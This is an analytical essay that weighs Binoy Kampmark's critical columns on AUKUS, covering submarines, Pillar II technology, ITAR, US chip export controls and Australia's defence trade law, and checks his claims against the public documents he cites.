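# Binoy Kampmark on US–China AI Rivalry, Chip Export Controls and AUKUS

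## Who Kampmark is and what the columns are about

Binoy Kampmark is an Australian academic and columnist who persistently criticises AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. He argues that Australian governments talk of sovereignty while handing control of the country's defence and technology policy to Washington. His AUKUS columns cover submarines, the sharing of advanced military technology, and the laws that govern this sharing.

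Kampmark teaches in a legal and dispute studies degree at RMIT University in Melbourne. The university's staff profile, *Binoy Kampmark*, lists him as a Senior Lecturer in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies, although its heading reads "Lecturer". He won the university medal at Queensland in 2001 and a Commonwealth Scholarship to the United Kingdom in 2004, and held a further scholarship at Selwyn College, Cambridge, in 2004 and 2005. His research combines law, international relations and history, and much of it concerns war, diplomacy, refugees and terrorism. The student projects on his profile include one on Australia's dealings with private military companies and another on American perceptions and misperceptions of China between 1941 and 1963. His background is in the history of diplomacy, and he relies on the people he quotes for shipyards and export law.

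He has also long written for the general public. RMIT named him its Academic Media Star of the Year every year from 2010 to 2013, and lists him as a regular contributor to The Conversation, Eureka Street, the American site CounterPunch and the New Zealand site Scoop. He also writes for On Line Opinion and the Australian Independent Media Network, a citizen journalism platform that published some of his AUKUS columns in September and November 2026.

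### How the columns work

A Kampmark column takes about six minutes to read. It starts from something in the news, such as a minister's trip, a bill or a speech, and argues through quotation and ridicule. Kampmark is unusually open about this method in *The Dooming of AUKUS* (2026). His target is Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, who says the United States will supply the promised submarines. Kampmark calls consulting Australian officials "a fruitless exercise" and recommends American sources instead. He quotes a 2022 letter in which two senators worried about overloading American shipyards, reports by Congress's research staff, and remarks by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who reviewed AUKUS in 2025. He also cites the Congressional Budget Office's finding that destroyers and submarines now take ten to eleven years to build, up from five to six in the 2000s.

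Kampmark's use of documents is sounder than his tone suggests, because readers can check these public sources, and their writers had no wish to help an Australian opponent of the pact. His interpretation of them is less reliable. He treats a January 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, as "damning" because it compares selling submarines to Australia with keeping them in the US Navy and running them from Australian ports. One consideration in the report is that boats sold to Australia "might not be available for use in a US-China crisis or conflict". Kampmark presents this passage as a sign that Australia has no guarantee of control. But the worry makes sense only if Australia could keep the boats out of an American war once it owned them. The passage therefore supports the narrower claim that some in Washington would rather not sell because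 a sale would give Australia that choice.

Colby is also an awkward source for Kampmark, who quotes his complaint that AUKUS will yield more submarines only in ten to twenty years, well after the "window of maximum danger". That objection assumes a real and near danger, but *Skidding Pacts* had described the threat behind defence budgets as "fictional" (Kampmark, 2026). Kampmark can consistently use Colby to show that the submarines may not come, but not to show that nobody needs them.

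*Skidding Pacts* shows Kampmark at his most polemical. Its subject is Michael Pezzullo, a former head of Australia's Home Affairs Department, who defended AUKUS in a speech to a public inquiry and wrote in a published version that joining the three countries' submarine industries would create an "exclusive club of undersea dominance". Kampmark replies that "subservience" would be the better word, since Australian taxpayers are financing American and British shipyards "without any enforceable undertaking of returns". He has an argument there, and the sums are large. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Relations* (2026), Australia had reportedly paid American submarine builders about US$2 billion of the US$3 billion it had pledged by December 2025. Kampmark also spends a long paragraph on Pezzullo's dismissal in 2023 and the 14 breaches of the government code of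 conduct that an inquiry found. Those breaches may affect how far to trust Pezzullo, but they have no bearing on whether China threatens Australia, and they don't answer his remark that Japan and the Philippines are frightened of Beijing.

The columns are therefore excellent evidence of what Kampmark thinks and an adequate guide to documents that Australian ministers would rather not discuss. Readers have to check disputed facts in the documents themselves.

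### AUKUS and its two pillars

AUKUS has two pillars. Pillar I is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Pillar II covers joint development of other military technology. The three governments usually speak of stability in the Indo-Pacific, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some defence experts and members of Congress describe the partnership more bluntly as a response to China's growing military power.

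Under the March 2023 plan for Pillar I, American and British submarines first visit and rotate through Australian bases. The United States then sells Australia three to five Virginia-class boats, and Australia builds a new design, the SSN-AUKUS, with British and American help, for delivery in the late 2030s and early 2040s. According to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026), the ministers in May 2026 welcomed a proposal for Australia to take three Virginia-class boats already in American service instead of a mix of new and used ones. They said this would simplify supply and maintenance. Kampmark calls these boats "hand-me-downs from richer relatives".

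The leaders' launch statement of September 2021, archived in the Australian government's PM Transcripts, named four fields for Pillar II: cyber capabilities, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and additional undersea capabilities. In April 2022 the partners added hypersonic and counter-hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing, according to a 2023 explainer from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving an enemy's sensors and radios, and protecting one's own. Nicastro (2024) counted at least eight working groups in *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a briefing for Congress, six for technologies and two for ways of working. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* now lists only the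 six technologies, with autonomy grouped with artificial intelligence.

The list is abstract, and the actual work is often modest in scale. In a September 2024 statement, also held in PM Transcripts, the three leaders described AI algorithms that process data from sonar buoys, the floating listening devices that navies drop to find submarines, so that operators can decide faster. The first "signature project" came only in May 2026 and covers payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) defines payloads as whatever the vehicle carries for its mission, including sensors, navigation or offensive capabilities. Even supporters of the pact are impatient. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a paper from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Bryce Barros argues for judging Pillar II by how quickly the forces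 get equipment they need, and warns that successful experiments alone do not supply it.

The origin of this technology matters to Kampmark's argument, which he applied to Pillar II in a 2022 column. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and the United States Studies Centre expected most of the advances to come from companies and universities. Unlike a submarine deal, which is made between governments, a quantum sensor may begin in a physics department with students from a dozen countries. A law about sharing military technology can then apply to people who have never thought of themselves as part of the arms trade.

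### Export controls and the two American systems

An export control is a law that requires a government permit, or licence, before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. Sending a design file abroad or training a foreign engineer can require a licence, just as shipping a missile does. The United States runs two systems that matter here, and they are easy to confuse because both can still apply to an American product after it reaches another country.

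The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR, are the State Department's rules on exporting military items and knowledge, and they also bind allies who receive such items. If an Australian company builds a drone around an American guidance unit covered by the rules, it must get the State Department's approval before selling the drone to another country, however much of the drone is Australian. Kampmark describes this requirement correctly in *Sovereignty Surrendered*, a November 2023 column for Scoop, though he mistakenly calls the rules the "International Trade in Arms Regulations". He adds, drawing on a paper by William Greenwalt and Tom Corben, that the American executive has wide discretion over what counts as a "defence article". The rules limit an allied government's freedom to decide whom to arm, and they did so long before AUKUS.

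AUKUS has loosened American export controls for Australia and Britain. *AUKUS States Advance Their Partnership* (2025), a legal survey, describes the terms. In December 2023 Congress required the president to exempt defence trade with the two countries from licensing if each applied export controls comparable to America's to items of American origin and gave the United States a similar exemption. The State Department certified in August 2024 that both had done so. Approved bodies in the three countries can now trade many defence items without individual permits, an arrangement officials call a licence-free environment. Some technologies remain excluded, though the ministers promised in May 2026 to shorten the list, and the exemption gives no general permission to sell American technology to a fourth country. Australia's 2023 trade bill, which prompted the Scoop column, is part of this bargain.

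The chip controls come from a different department and have a different target. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which deal largely with dual-use goods. Chips are the standard example, since they run smartphones as well as missile defences. In October 2022 the bureau greatly widened the regulations to keep advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) gives the official reasoning that advanced computing could improve China's military decision-making, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons design. The controls also cover some chips that foreign manufacturers make with American software or technology, so a factory outside the United States may need an American licence to sell to a Chinese customer.

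One example is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American AI chips may still rent time on them in a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, which targets this practice, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

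ITAR sets the terms on which allies may use American arms, while the chip controls deny a rival the means to build its own advanced computing. The division is not entirely clean, because the Commerce Department's regulations also cover Australian trade in dual-use goods, and *AUKUS States Advance Their Partnership* records that Washington amended them alongside ITAR in August 2024. The November 2026 rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries that are not its main target. The distinction still matters for judging Kampmark, because the complaint that an ally loses control of its own inventions concerns ITAR and Australian laws modelled on it. Evidence about chips for China does little to support or refute that complaint.

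### The central claim

Kampmark argues that alignment with Washington takes away Australia's independence and increases the danger it is meant to reduce. In his account, Australia pays for American and British industry, adopts American rules and hosts American forces, and in return gets promises that Washington can revise. He sees what ministers call sovereign capability as dependence.

Kampmark says outright that Australia is losing its independence. In the Scoop column he writes that "control is set to be wrested from Australia", and he ends by calling the country a "pliable satellite". He mostly implies, rather than states, that Australia is also in more danger. In the same column he mentions the "garrisoning" of Australia by American forces and the stationing of nuclear-capable B-52 bombers in the Northern Territory, and he leaves the reader to infer that such bases would be attacked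 in a war between the United States and China. That inference is plausible, but it needs an argument about how Beijing would choose its targets and what it would do if the bombers were absent.

The governments argue that a better-armed alliance makes war less likely through deterrence and gives Australia weapons and knowledge it could not develop alone. Kampmark is not alone in doubting the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports "rising voices" in Australia that question American reliability and want more strategic autonomy. It also cites a March 2025 poll in which 80 per cent of respondents called the alliance very or fairly important to Australia's security, despite low trust in the United States to act responsibly in the world. Most Australians seem to share some of Kampmark's distrust but draw the opposite conclusion. They may think Australia is safer depending on the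 United States than on its own, and to persuade them Kampmark would have to show what Australia would gain from independence.

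## AUKUS Pillar II and Australian technology

Kampmark's main attack on Pillar II is *AUKUS, Technology and Militarising Australia*, a column he wrote for CounterPunch in late July 2022. He was responding to *Laying the foundations for AUKUS*, a report by Jennifer Jackett for the United States Studies Centre. Jackett argues that Pillar II's six technologies, including AI, will matter more than the submarines and arrive much sooner. She also thinks the pact gives Australian governments a reason to repair the country's research and industry.

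Kampmark cites two of Jackett's figures. About 16 per cent of Australia's labour force in 2016 had a STEM qualification, against about 23 per cent of the American workforce, and Australian venture capital was less than half the OECD average. Kampmark's column slightly misstates the first figure by describing a STEM workforce "with 16 per cent of qualifications in the field", as though it were a share of qualifications rather than workers. He also calls the comparison a "belated admission", which is unfair because Jackett spends much of the report on what Australia does badly. Australia spent 1.8 per cent of GDP on research and development in 2019, against an OECD average of 2.5 per cent. The Defence Department's innovation schemes funded about A$441 million in projects over six years, of which less than 5 per cent led to exports and about 7 per cent produced something for the forces to acquire.

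Other passages in the report would have supported Kampmark's case better than the ones he quotes. Jackett writes that Australian inventions are often commercialised overseas, particularly in the United States. In many fields she wants Australia to be a "smart buyer, fast follower and adopter" of its partners' equipment, with greater self-reliance in only a few areas, such as guided weapons. These passages support the suspicion that Pillar II mostly means buying American. But Jackett argues that an economy of Australia's size can't lead in everything and can't afford to try, and Kampmark never answers that argument.

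### Who pays for the think tanks

The column opens by describing Australian think tanks as "tanked with cash from US sources", and Kampmark calls the United States Studies Centre "a loudspeaker for Washington's opinions". He is right about the American money. The centre's *Sources of funding* lists the State Department, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman among its supporters. Lockheed Martin is also a partner in a missile-making programme that Jackett presents as good for Australia. Honi Soit, the University of Sydney's student newspaper, cited Australia's register of foreign influence in reporting that the centre had arranged with the State Department to carry out "general political lobbying" in 2019, including a conference and policy recommendations.

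Kampmark leaves out the Australian government's funding of the centre. Brumby and Sheehan (2012), in *Evaluation Report*, recorded that the government gave A$25 million to the American Australian Association, a private body, to set up the centre and support related work elsewhere. According to GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), an entry in the government's grants register, the Defence Department later awarded the association A$26.95 million to support the centre and a sister institution in Perth between 2018 and 2026. The department responsible for AUKUS was therefore helping to fund research that favours AUKUS. That is at least as awkward for public debate as the American contribution, and it fits badly with Kampmark's portrayal of the centre as a foreign agent in Sydney.

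He comes closer to evidence of influence in *The US Studies Centre* (2023), which quotes Michael Baume, a former deputy chairman of the association. Baume promised in 2006 that if anti-American prejudice broke out at the centre, "the AAA would pull the funding". A threat like that could well discourage researchers from writing certain things. The centre says it has sole editorial control and refuses work when a partner wants a predetermined conclusion.

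Whether Jackett is right, about venture capital or anything else, does not depend on who paid for her report, and Kampmark repeats her figures without disputing them. Funding is a reason to look harder at the parts of a report that rest on judgement, and at the options its author passes over. Jackett assumes that Australia needs the partnership and does not compare it with a more independent policy. Kampmark could fairly have objected to that, but he would then have had to make the comparison himself.

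### Provocation and deterrence

Jackett judges that Australia faces "a more hostile Indo-Pacific". Kampmark replies that AUKUS has done much to produce this hostility by putting countries in the region, above all China, "on military notice". He offers no evidence, but academics have made a similar case. ANU Reporter's *AUKUS is using military muscle to stop war* includes a warning that a pact meant to contain China could instead provoke it and feed a regional build-up. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, a rival arms in response because it cannot be sure the weapons are defensive, and both end up less safe.

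The timing of China's rise in defence spending counts against Kampmark's argument here. The Lowy Institute's *Deterring at a distance* puts the rise at 75 per cent over ten years, compared with an average of 33 per cent among the next 25 largest countries in the region. China now spends more than all of them combined. Much of that growth came before AUKUS was announced in September 2021, so AUKUS can't have caused that part.

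The narrower claim that the pact has drawn China's attention to Australia in particular still stands. The Heritage Foundation's *Don’t Delay Recommitting to AUKUS* supports the pact but makes a similar point, that Beijing showed little concern about American forces in Australia until AUKUS raised the prospect of more nuclear-powered submarines nearby. Another Lowy Institute article, *The United States and Australia’s AUKUS Delusion*, accepts both that Australia's fears of China are reasonable and that the tighter alliance exposes Australia to danger.

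Defenders of the pact can accept the added exposure and still favour it because they think it makes war less likely. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS needs more drones and less drama* argues that Beijing would be less certain it could win a war over Taiwan if its navy were likely to suffer heavier losses. China's fleet is far larger than Australia's and still growing, so Australia has no hope of matching it ship for ship. Cheap uncrewed weapons offer another way to inflict losses, and the article cites Ukraine, which drove back Russia's Black Sea fleet with aerial and surface drones after losing most of its own navy. If this reasoning is right, Australians might sensibly accept a higher risk of being attacked during a war because the war itself would be less likely.

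Chinese alarm about AUKUS doesn't show whether the pact deters or provokes Beijing, because both sides can cite it as evidence. A headline in The Interpreter's *AUKUS, explained* presents that alarm as a reason for Donald Trump to support the pact, while Kampmark would presumably call it proof of provocation. The better test is whether Beijing becomes more cautious or arms faster, though outsiders can see faster arming much more easily than caution. The provocation argument is also stronger against American bombers and submarines on Australian bases than against Pillar II, which by mid-2026 had given the three forces little new equipment to alarm or deter anyone.

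### Civilian research

Kampmark gives only a few lines to civilian needs. He complains that Jackett's report doesn't address climate change, poverty or disease and "has nothing to do with" using technology for good causes. He doesn't claim that Pillar II takes scientists away from such work, though a reader could easily infer it.

His later writing adds little. In CounterPunch's *AUKUS* (2025), he tells readers to forget the submarines and look at the second pillar, then turns to the consultancy fees of retired American naval officers. Green Left's version of the same column, *AUKUS ‘defence’* (2025), describes the pillar as "all about entrenching the military-industrial complex into Australian universities". Those words do not appear in CounterPunch and may be an editor's, but Kampmark had already linked AUKUS and universities in *AUKUS and militarising Australia’s universities* (2023),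 which begins with underpaid casual academics and the insecurity of university life. In a book that Green Left reviewed in *New book exposes AUKUS for deepening militarism, ties with US imperialism*, Sian Troath argues that universities under funding pressure are coming to rely on military research contracts.

The best evidence for diversion comes, unexpectedly, from Jackett. She writes that Australia has no surplus of STEM workers to fill American and British gaps, and she cites an estimate that the country needed 25,000 more people in cyber security alone. With such a shortage, a new defence programme will hire some skilled people away from other employers. Jackett also wants secure research precincts where universities would work under the leadership of the Defence Department's science organisation. One of her aims is to help academics ask questions relevant to Defence, which is a strong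 example of what Kampmark fears.

To ease the shortage, she proposes faster visas for researchers and an "AUKUS visa" that would let specialists work in all three countries. Australia already relies heavily on immigration, as 56 per cent of its university-qualified STEM workforce was born overseas. She also calls for more basic research and for investments with civilian benefits, so Kampmark's phrase "nothing to do with" is too strong.

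Whether the supply of researchers would grow faster than defence demand for them depends largely on how much Australia spends on Pillar II. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*, on AUKUS, notes that the government's defence investment plan does not specify this amount for 2024–25 to 2033–34. Without a budget, it is hard to estimate how many researchers the work will employ, let alone what they would otherwise have done.

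### From the swarm trial to the signature project

Jackett had promised that Pillar II would deliver results sooner than the submarines, and the partners began quickly. In April 2023 they tested AI-enabled equipment that worked together as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time. The Pentagon official Mara Karlin described the trial in the US Air Force's *DOD Official Says AUKUS Partnership Strengthens Indo-Pacific Security*. But usable equipment was slow to follow, and by April 2025 Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator on the armed services committee, wanted "some definition and some choices" for the pillar. Kampmark cited the remark in Scoop's *Dotty And Cretinous* and called the whole pact "nebulous".

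He had a point, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2022 column, because a programme too vague to produce anything poses little threat to Australian science. Kampmark can consistently hold both views only if the damage comes from the political alignment, regardless of the technology.

The British defence secretary, John Healey, came close to endorsing the complaint at the Singapore meeting of 30 May 2026. He admitted in the *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026) that the partners had for too long "talked too much and delivered too little". The ministers were there to announce the signature project on undersea vehicles, and Healey pledged more than £150 million of British money. Marles spoke of "real dollars" and of getting equipment to the forces the following year, but neither he nor the American secretary, Pete Hegseth, said how much his own country would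 contribute.

The vehicles' intended uses, according to the ministers' joint statement reprinted by the Australian Naval Institute, include protecting seabed infrastructure, surveillance, strike, logistics, anti-submarine warfare and clearing mines. The list is long for a programme that critics had accused of lacking focus, but interchangeable payloads make it more reasonable because a navy can refit the same vehicle for different jobs. If deliveries begin in 2027, they will come before Australia's first Virginia-class submarine, expected in 2032, and Jackett will have been right about the timing. Even so, the first delivery would come five years after her report, which is slow for technology she described as urgent.

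It is too early to tell whether Kampmark was right to predict a "subordinated" Australian industry, because the ministers did not explain in their statement who will own the designs or how the three countries will divide the work. In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Gerald Mako argues that a larger role for Australian firms in software, testing and assurance would give Canberra practical leverage over how the partners design and use these systems. If Australia merely bought finished payloads instead, Kampmark's description would look accurate.

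Mako also raises a danger that Kampmark overlooks. Mako expects the payloads to use AI, although the ministers did not mention it in their statement. An autonomous vehicle in contested waters might misread a signal and start an exchange faster than its operators could react, and it might be unclear afterwards whether the act was deliberate. Mako wants the partners to agree, while they are still designing the equipment, on when such vehicles may operate without direct human oversight. For a critic who fears that AUKUS will pull Australia into a war, this objection is more useful than a general charge of militarisation because governments could act on it.

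### Alignment in the later columns

Kampmark's later columns are mostly about submarines, bases and obedience to Washington. He does not name Pillar II in *AUKUS Revamped*, his Scoop column on the August 2024 talks between American and Australian ministers, although its subtitle is "The Complete Militarisation Of Australia". He lists upgrades to the air bases at Darwin and Tindal and surveys of three more, and calls the rotation of American forces "occupation by another name". "Occupation" is the wrong word for forces that an elected government invited, though a government that relied on them might find it hard to ask them to leave.

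In a September 2026 column on submarines, Kampmark mocked Pezzullo for writing that Australia would prefer to fight an offensive campaign without calling on American combat forces. He took this for warmongering, but it is also a claim to the independence he accuses AUKUS of destroying. He should have addressed whether Australia could fight alone with submarines that depend on American parts and maintenance. He came nearer to this problem in a second column that November, when he stressed that Congress has the last say on the sale and quoted Colby calling such capabilities "our crown jewels".

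His disagreement with Jackett is clearest over missiles. She cites Australia's A$1 billion guided weapons enterprise, in which Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are partners, as a step towards sovereign capability. In *AUKUS Revamped*, Kampmark dismisses American cooperation with it as "artificial". Jackett is concerned about supply, and a factory on Australian soil could keep the forces armed if a war cut the shipping routes. But the factory would not by itself give Australia the control that concerns Kampmark, which includes being able to alter an American design or sell the missiles to another country without American permission.

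## Australia's defence trade law and control of its technology

*Sovereignty Surrendered*, Kampmark's November 2023 column in Scoop, is about permission to resell. The Australian government had just introduced a bill to make defence trade easier with its two AUKUS partners and harder with most other countries. Kampmark describes both parts of the bill accurately, but he is less careful about who gains control of what.

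### What the bill changed

Australia bases its controls on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, which includes goods, software and technical knowledge. Part 1 covers military items and Part 2 dual-use ones. Under the old law, people generally needed a permit to send listed technology abroad, but not to share it with a foreigner inside Australia.

Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* removes most permit requirements for defence trade with the United States and Britain. Australians can supply most listed items to the citizens, companies and governments of those countries without a permit, provided the items stay within the three AUKUS members. Suppliers must also register and notify the Australian Department of Defence before each transfer, according to the department's *Licence free environment*.

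The Act creates three offences involving other foreigners, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. The first covers giving listed technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit. The second applies to Australians overseas who help foreigners design, build or use military equipment. The third applies to people abroad who obtained military or especially sensitive dual-use items from Australia and pass them on without Australian permission.

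Kampmark quotes two ministers' arguments for the bill. Richard Marles said it would release "billions of dollars in investment", cut red tape and protect Australia's most advanced military technology. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, called it an important step towards acquiring the nuclear-powered submarines. Kampmark replies that the two men "are offering Australia's defence base to the State Department and the Pentagon".

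The text of the Act doesn't support that claim. An Australian minister decides whether to grant a permit, based on whether the activity would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. If a wholly Australian product is sold to a buyer in Indonesia, the Act gives the US government no role in approving the sale.

Washington greatly influenced the Act's contents. Greenwalt and Corben, in *AUKUS enablers?* (2024), describe the argument in Congress over how closely Australian law had to match American law before Australia could be exempted from ITAR. Leading Republicans thought Australia's controls were good enough. The State Department and senior Democrats wanted changes first, partly because Australian law did not stop people from giving controlled technology to foreigners inside Australia. They also worried about Chinese espionage, and cited a former US Marine pilot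 in Australia whom American authorities accused of training Chinese military pilots. The stricter side won, and Greenwalt and Corben conclude that Canberra had little choice but to accept its terms.

Kampmark would have had a stronger case if he had complained about this. Australia's parliament can still relax the new offences, but doing so would risk losing the exemption, because the State Department judges whether the two systems remain comparable.

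### How American permission follows a product

The complaint about ITAR is mainly that re-exports need State Department permission, a feature known as extraterritoriality. In the May 2023 United States Studies Centre paper that Kampmark cites, Greenwalt and Corben write that most other countries approve an export once and then trust the recipient. The United States is not unique, though, as the paper mentions that Poland had to ask Germany before sending its German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine.

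ITAR's extraterritorial reach does more damage because the rules set no minimum level of importance for the items they cover. Greenwalt and Corben complain that a bolt with a military serial number can attract the same legal attention as the armour on an Abrams tank, even if civilians can buy the same bolt in shops. The rules also cover knowledge, so if an American engineer contributes controlled know-how to an allied design, the resulting product may need American permission for the rest of its life. People in the industry call this the ITAR "taint".

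Suppose a company in Adelaide writes AI software that steers vehicles when satellite signals fail, and sells it in a box with an American motion sensor that ITAR controls. Under the present exemption, the supplier can ship the sensor to Adelaide without an individual licence if both firms are approved and the sensor is not on the list of excluded technologies. The company can sell the finished box to an approved British firm on the same terms.

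Then the Norwegian army asks for forty of the boxes. The company needs a permit from the Australian government, as it would have before the reform, and authorisation from the State Department, even if the American sensor makes up only 2 per cent of the price. If the State Department refuses or takes too long, Norway will probably buy something else. Fitting a French sensor instead would remove the need for American authorisation only if the company had used nothing else American, including controlled technical data, to design or build the box.

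The 2023 bill makes a difference only later, if a Norwegian supplier wants to pass the boxes on to another country. The supplier might now need Canberra's permission as well. The bill thus adds an Australian veto to the American one, which comes from ITAR and is much older.

AUKUS has not removed the American veto over onward transfers of defence technology. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final rule on the exemption, confirms that sending an American item from an AUKUS partner to a third country still requires US authorisation, as does re-exporting a product that an ally has made from American technical data received under the exemption. One commenter had asked the department to let allied governments approve such transfers when the goods were going to NATO members or other close partners in support of AUKUS. The department refused, saying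 Congress had meant to ease trade among the three countries, not onward sales. It did add an exemption for moving equipment abroad to support the three countries' own forces.

Kampmark is right on this point. Australian companies that use American technology still can't choose their customers freely, and the State Department declined a chance to change that. Companies can avoid the problem by leaving out American parts, and the 2023 paper reports that some already make ITAR-free radars, drones and software. But that strategy may now be worth less. One person in the industry told Greenwalt and Corben that "there is no advantage anymore" in a product free of the ITAR taint, because Australian law now has a long reach too.

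### Greenwalt's complaint

Kampmark relies mainly on Bill Greenwalt, who helped draft American defence procurement law. Greenwalt told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that Australia "got nothing except the hope that the US will remove process barriers", and that removing them would let America "essentially steal and control Australian technology faster". In an email to the trade publication Breaking Defense, he wrote that Australia had adopted the American system "lock, stock and barrel" and had probably set itself back 50 years.

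"Nothing except the hope" was a fair description in November 2023, because Australia had introduced its bill before Congress had promised anything in return. Australia took a risk by making the first concession, but Congress authorised the exemption the following month, and it took effect on 1 September 2024.

In the 2024 report, Greenwalt and Corben also call fears that Australia would broadly emulate ITAR "not entirely accurate", and point out that Australia had been modelling its controls on American ones since 2012. They identify an important difference between the two systems: ITAR controls a product indefinitely, whereas Australian officials said that their control over re-supply would lapse after "months, not decades". The Act allows regulations to set that period, and exempts dual-use items from the re-supply offence when they move within, to or from a country on an approved list.

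The two men still feared an "Australian taint" that would make foreign firms wary of working with Australians. They also noted the odd prospect that if American weapons came to contain controlled Australian technology, Canberra could gain a say over what the United States did with them. Kampmark, who describes a one-way surrender, does not allow for this. It is only a possibility, however, and far more American technology goes into Australian equipment than the reverse.

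Kampmark tells his readers almost nothing about what Greenwalt wants. The 2023 paper calls AUKUS a "generational opportunity" and argues for reforming ITAR so that the three countries can develop weapons together quickly enough to deter China. The "eight deadly sins" that Kampmark reproduces from it are problems to fix "for AUKUS to succeed", whereas Kampmark thinks the partnership itself is the mistake. Greenwalt's account of how ITAR harms allies is strong evidence, because he supports the alliance and has no reason to exaggerate ITAR's defects to discredit it. But he does not support the conclusion that Australia should keep its distance, since his remedy would tie Australian industry more closely to American industry than the present law does.

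The paper's publisher is awkward for Kampmark too. In 2022 he dismissed the United States Studies Centre as a loudspeaker for Washington, but in 2023 he relied on its research to accuse Washington of an "outdated superpower mindset", a phrase he took from the paper. He may also have taken his wrong name for ITAR from the paper's executive summary, which contains the same error. None of this makes his 2023 column wrong, but the paper does weaken his 2022 attack on the centre, because a mere mouthpiece would probably not have published such a harsh account of the State Department.

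### The scientists' objection

Chennupati Jagadish, then president of the Australian Academy of Science, accepted that the bill would help him work with Americans and Britons, but feared that he would need a permit to collaborate with other foreign nationals. "Without it, my collaborations could see me jailed," he said. He compared the bill to extending Australia's backyard to include the United States and Britain while raising the fence around it.

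After months of lobbying by universities, the government changed the bill. The final Act leaves technology from "fundamental research" outside the controls. The term covers both basic and applied research if the researchers intend to publish the results or would ordinarily share them widely, and if nobody has restricted disclosure for security or defence reasons. Jagadish welcomed the change, saying in Science|Business' *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration* (2024) that it gave scientists more confidence that they could speak at a conference or teach a doctoral student without breaking the law.

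Further exceptions depend on who receives the technology. Permanent residents count as Australians under the Act. Researchers can also generally share listed technology inside Australia with citizens of countries on the government's Foreign Country List, and with people who hold a suitable security clearance from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States. In March 2024 the list included most members of the European Union. India, Singapore, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia were not on it, although universities regarded them as important partners. The minister can add countries without returning to parliament.

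An Indian doctoral student in Melbourne might work on quantum sensors. If the research group plans to publish openly, the student's supervisor needs no permit under the new offence. If a defence agency funds the work and restricts publication, the research exemption no longer applies. The supervisor may then need a permit to share listed technology with the student, unless the student has permanent residence or a recognised clearance, or India has joined the list of exempt countries. The supervisor would probably not need a permit for a German student.

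The amendments therefore addressed Jagadish's fear for open science, but much of that fear still applies to restricted military research, the kind Pillar II exists to encourage. Software may be another gap, because the Act's definition applies the research exemption to "technology" but not to software, which it lists separately. This could matter for AI projects, which often produce code, but only if the code is of a type on the control list.

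David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, still called the law "an act of collective destruction" that would cut Australian scientists off from most of the world. That overstates the effect of an Act that exempts most publishable research. Kampmark wrote his column before the amendments, but anyone who cites Jagadish's warning today should add that Jagadish later welcomed the Act.

### The exemption in use

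The government expected the reforms to remove about 900 Australian export permits a year, covering trade worth A$5 billion. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian defence industry reaping the benefits of AUKUS trade reforms* (2025) reported in February 2025 that more than 210 companies had gained access and had made over A$25 million in licence-free exports in less than six months. That is about 1 per cent of the pace the government's estimate implies. The comparison is rough because a permit's value is the amount its holder may export, not the amount it ships, and because companies need time to register. Even so, the early exports were small compared with the billions Marles had spoken of when promoting the reforms.

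Membership has since grown. By December 2025 the State Department counted more than 700 approved users in Australia and Britain together, without giving a separate Australian figure. Joining is easier for American companies, which generally need only be registered with the State Department and eligible for its licences, while Australian companies must pass a vetting process that involves both governments.

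Approved companies seem to have been slow to use the licence exemptions. In February 2026 senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters about using them more. The letters did not change the law, and officials probably would not have needed to write them if companies had already been using the exemptions with confidence. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), a joint factsheet, urges industry to use the exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications".

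The excluded technologies are a bigger limitation. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list ruled out about 18 per cent of them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is quick for a system known for delays. But the percentage gives a request for spare parts the same weight as one for a new sonar, and the list deliberately covers sensitive technology. Greenwalt and Corben warned that the result would be "AUKUS by country, but not by technology". Greenwalt said at the launch of their report that most of Pillar II would be "impossible to execute" under the reformed rules, according to Breaking Defense's *AUKUS ITAR changes not much help for Pillar 2 tech*.

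"Impossible" was too strong, since companies can still apply for licences and the partners have since launched a joint project on underwater drones. But the project also shows what he meant, because Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) points out that the excluded list still contains classified payloads for such drones, so the most sensitive work may need ordinary licences. In the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* of 30 May 2026, the ministers promised to shorten the list, but no amended list had appeared two days later. Squire Patton Boggs called the promise a political undertaking.

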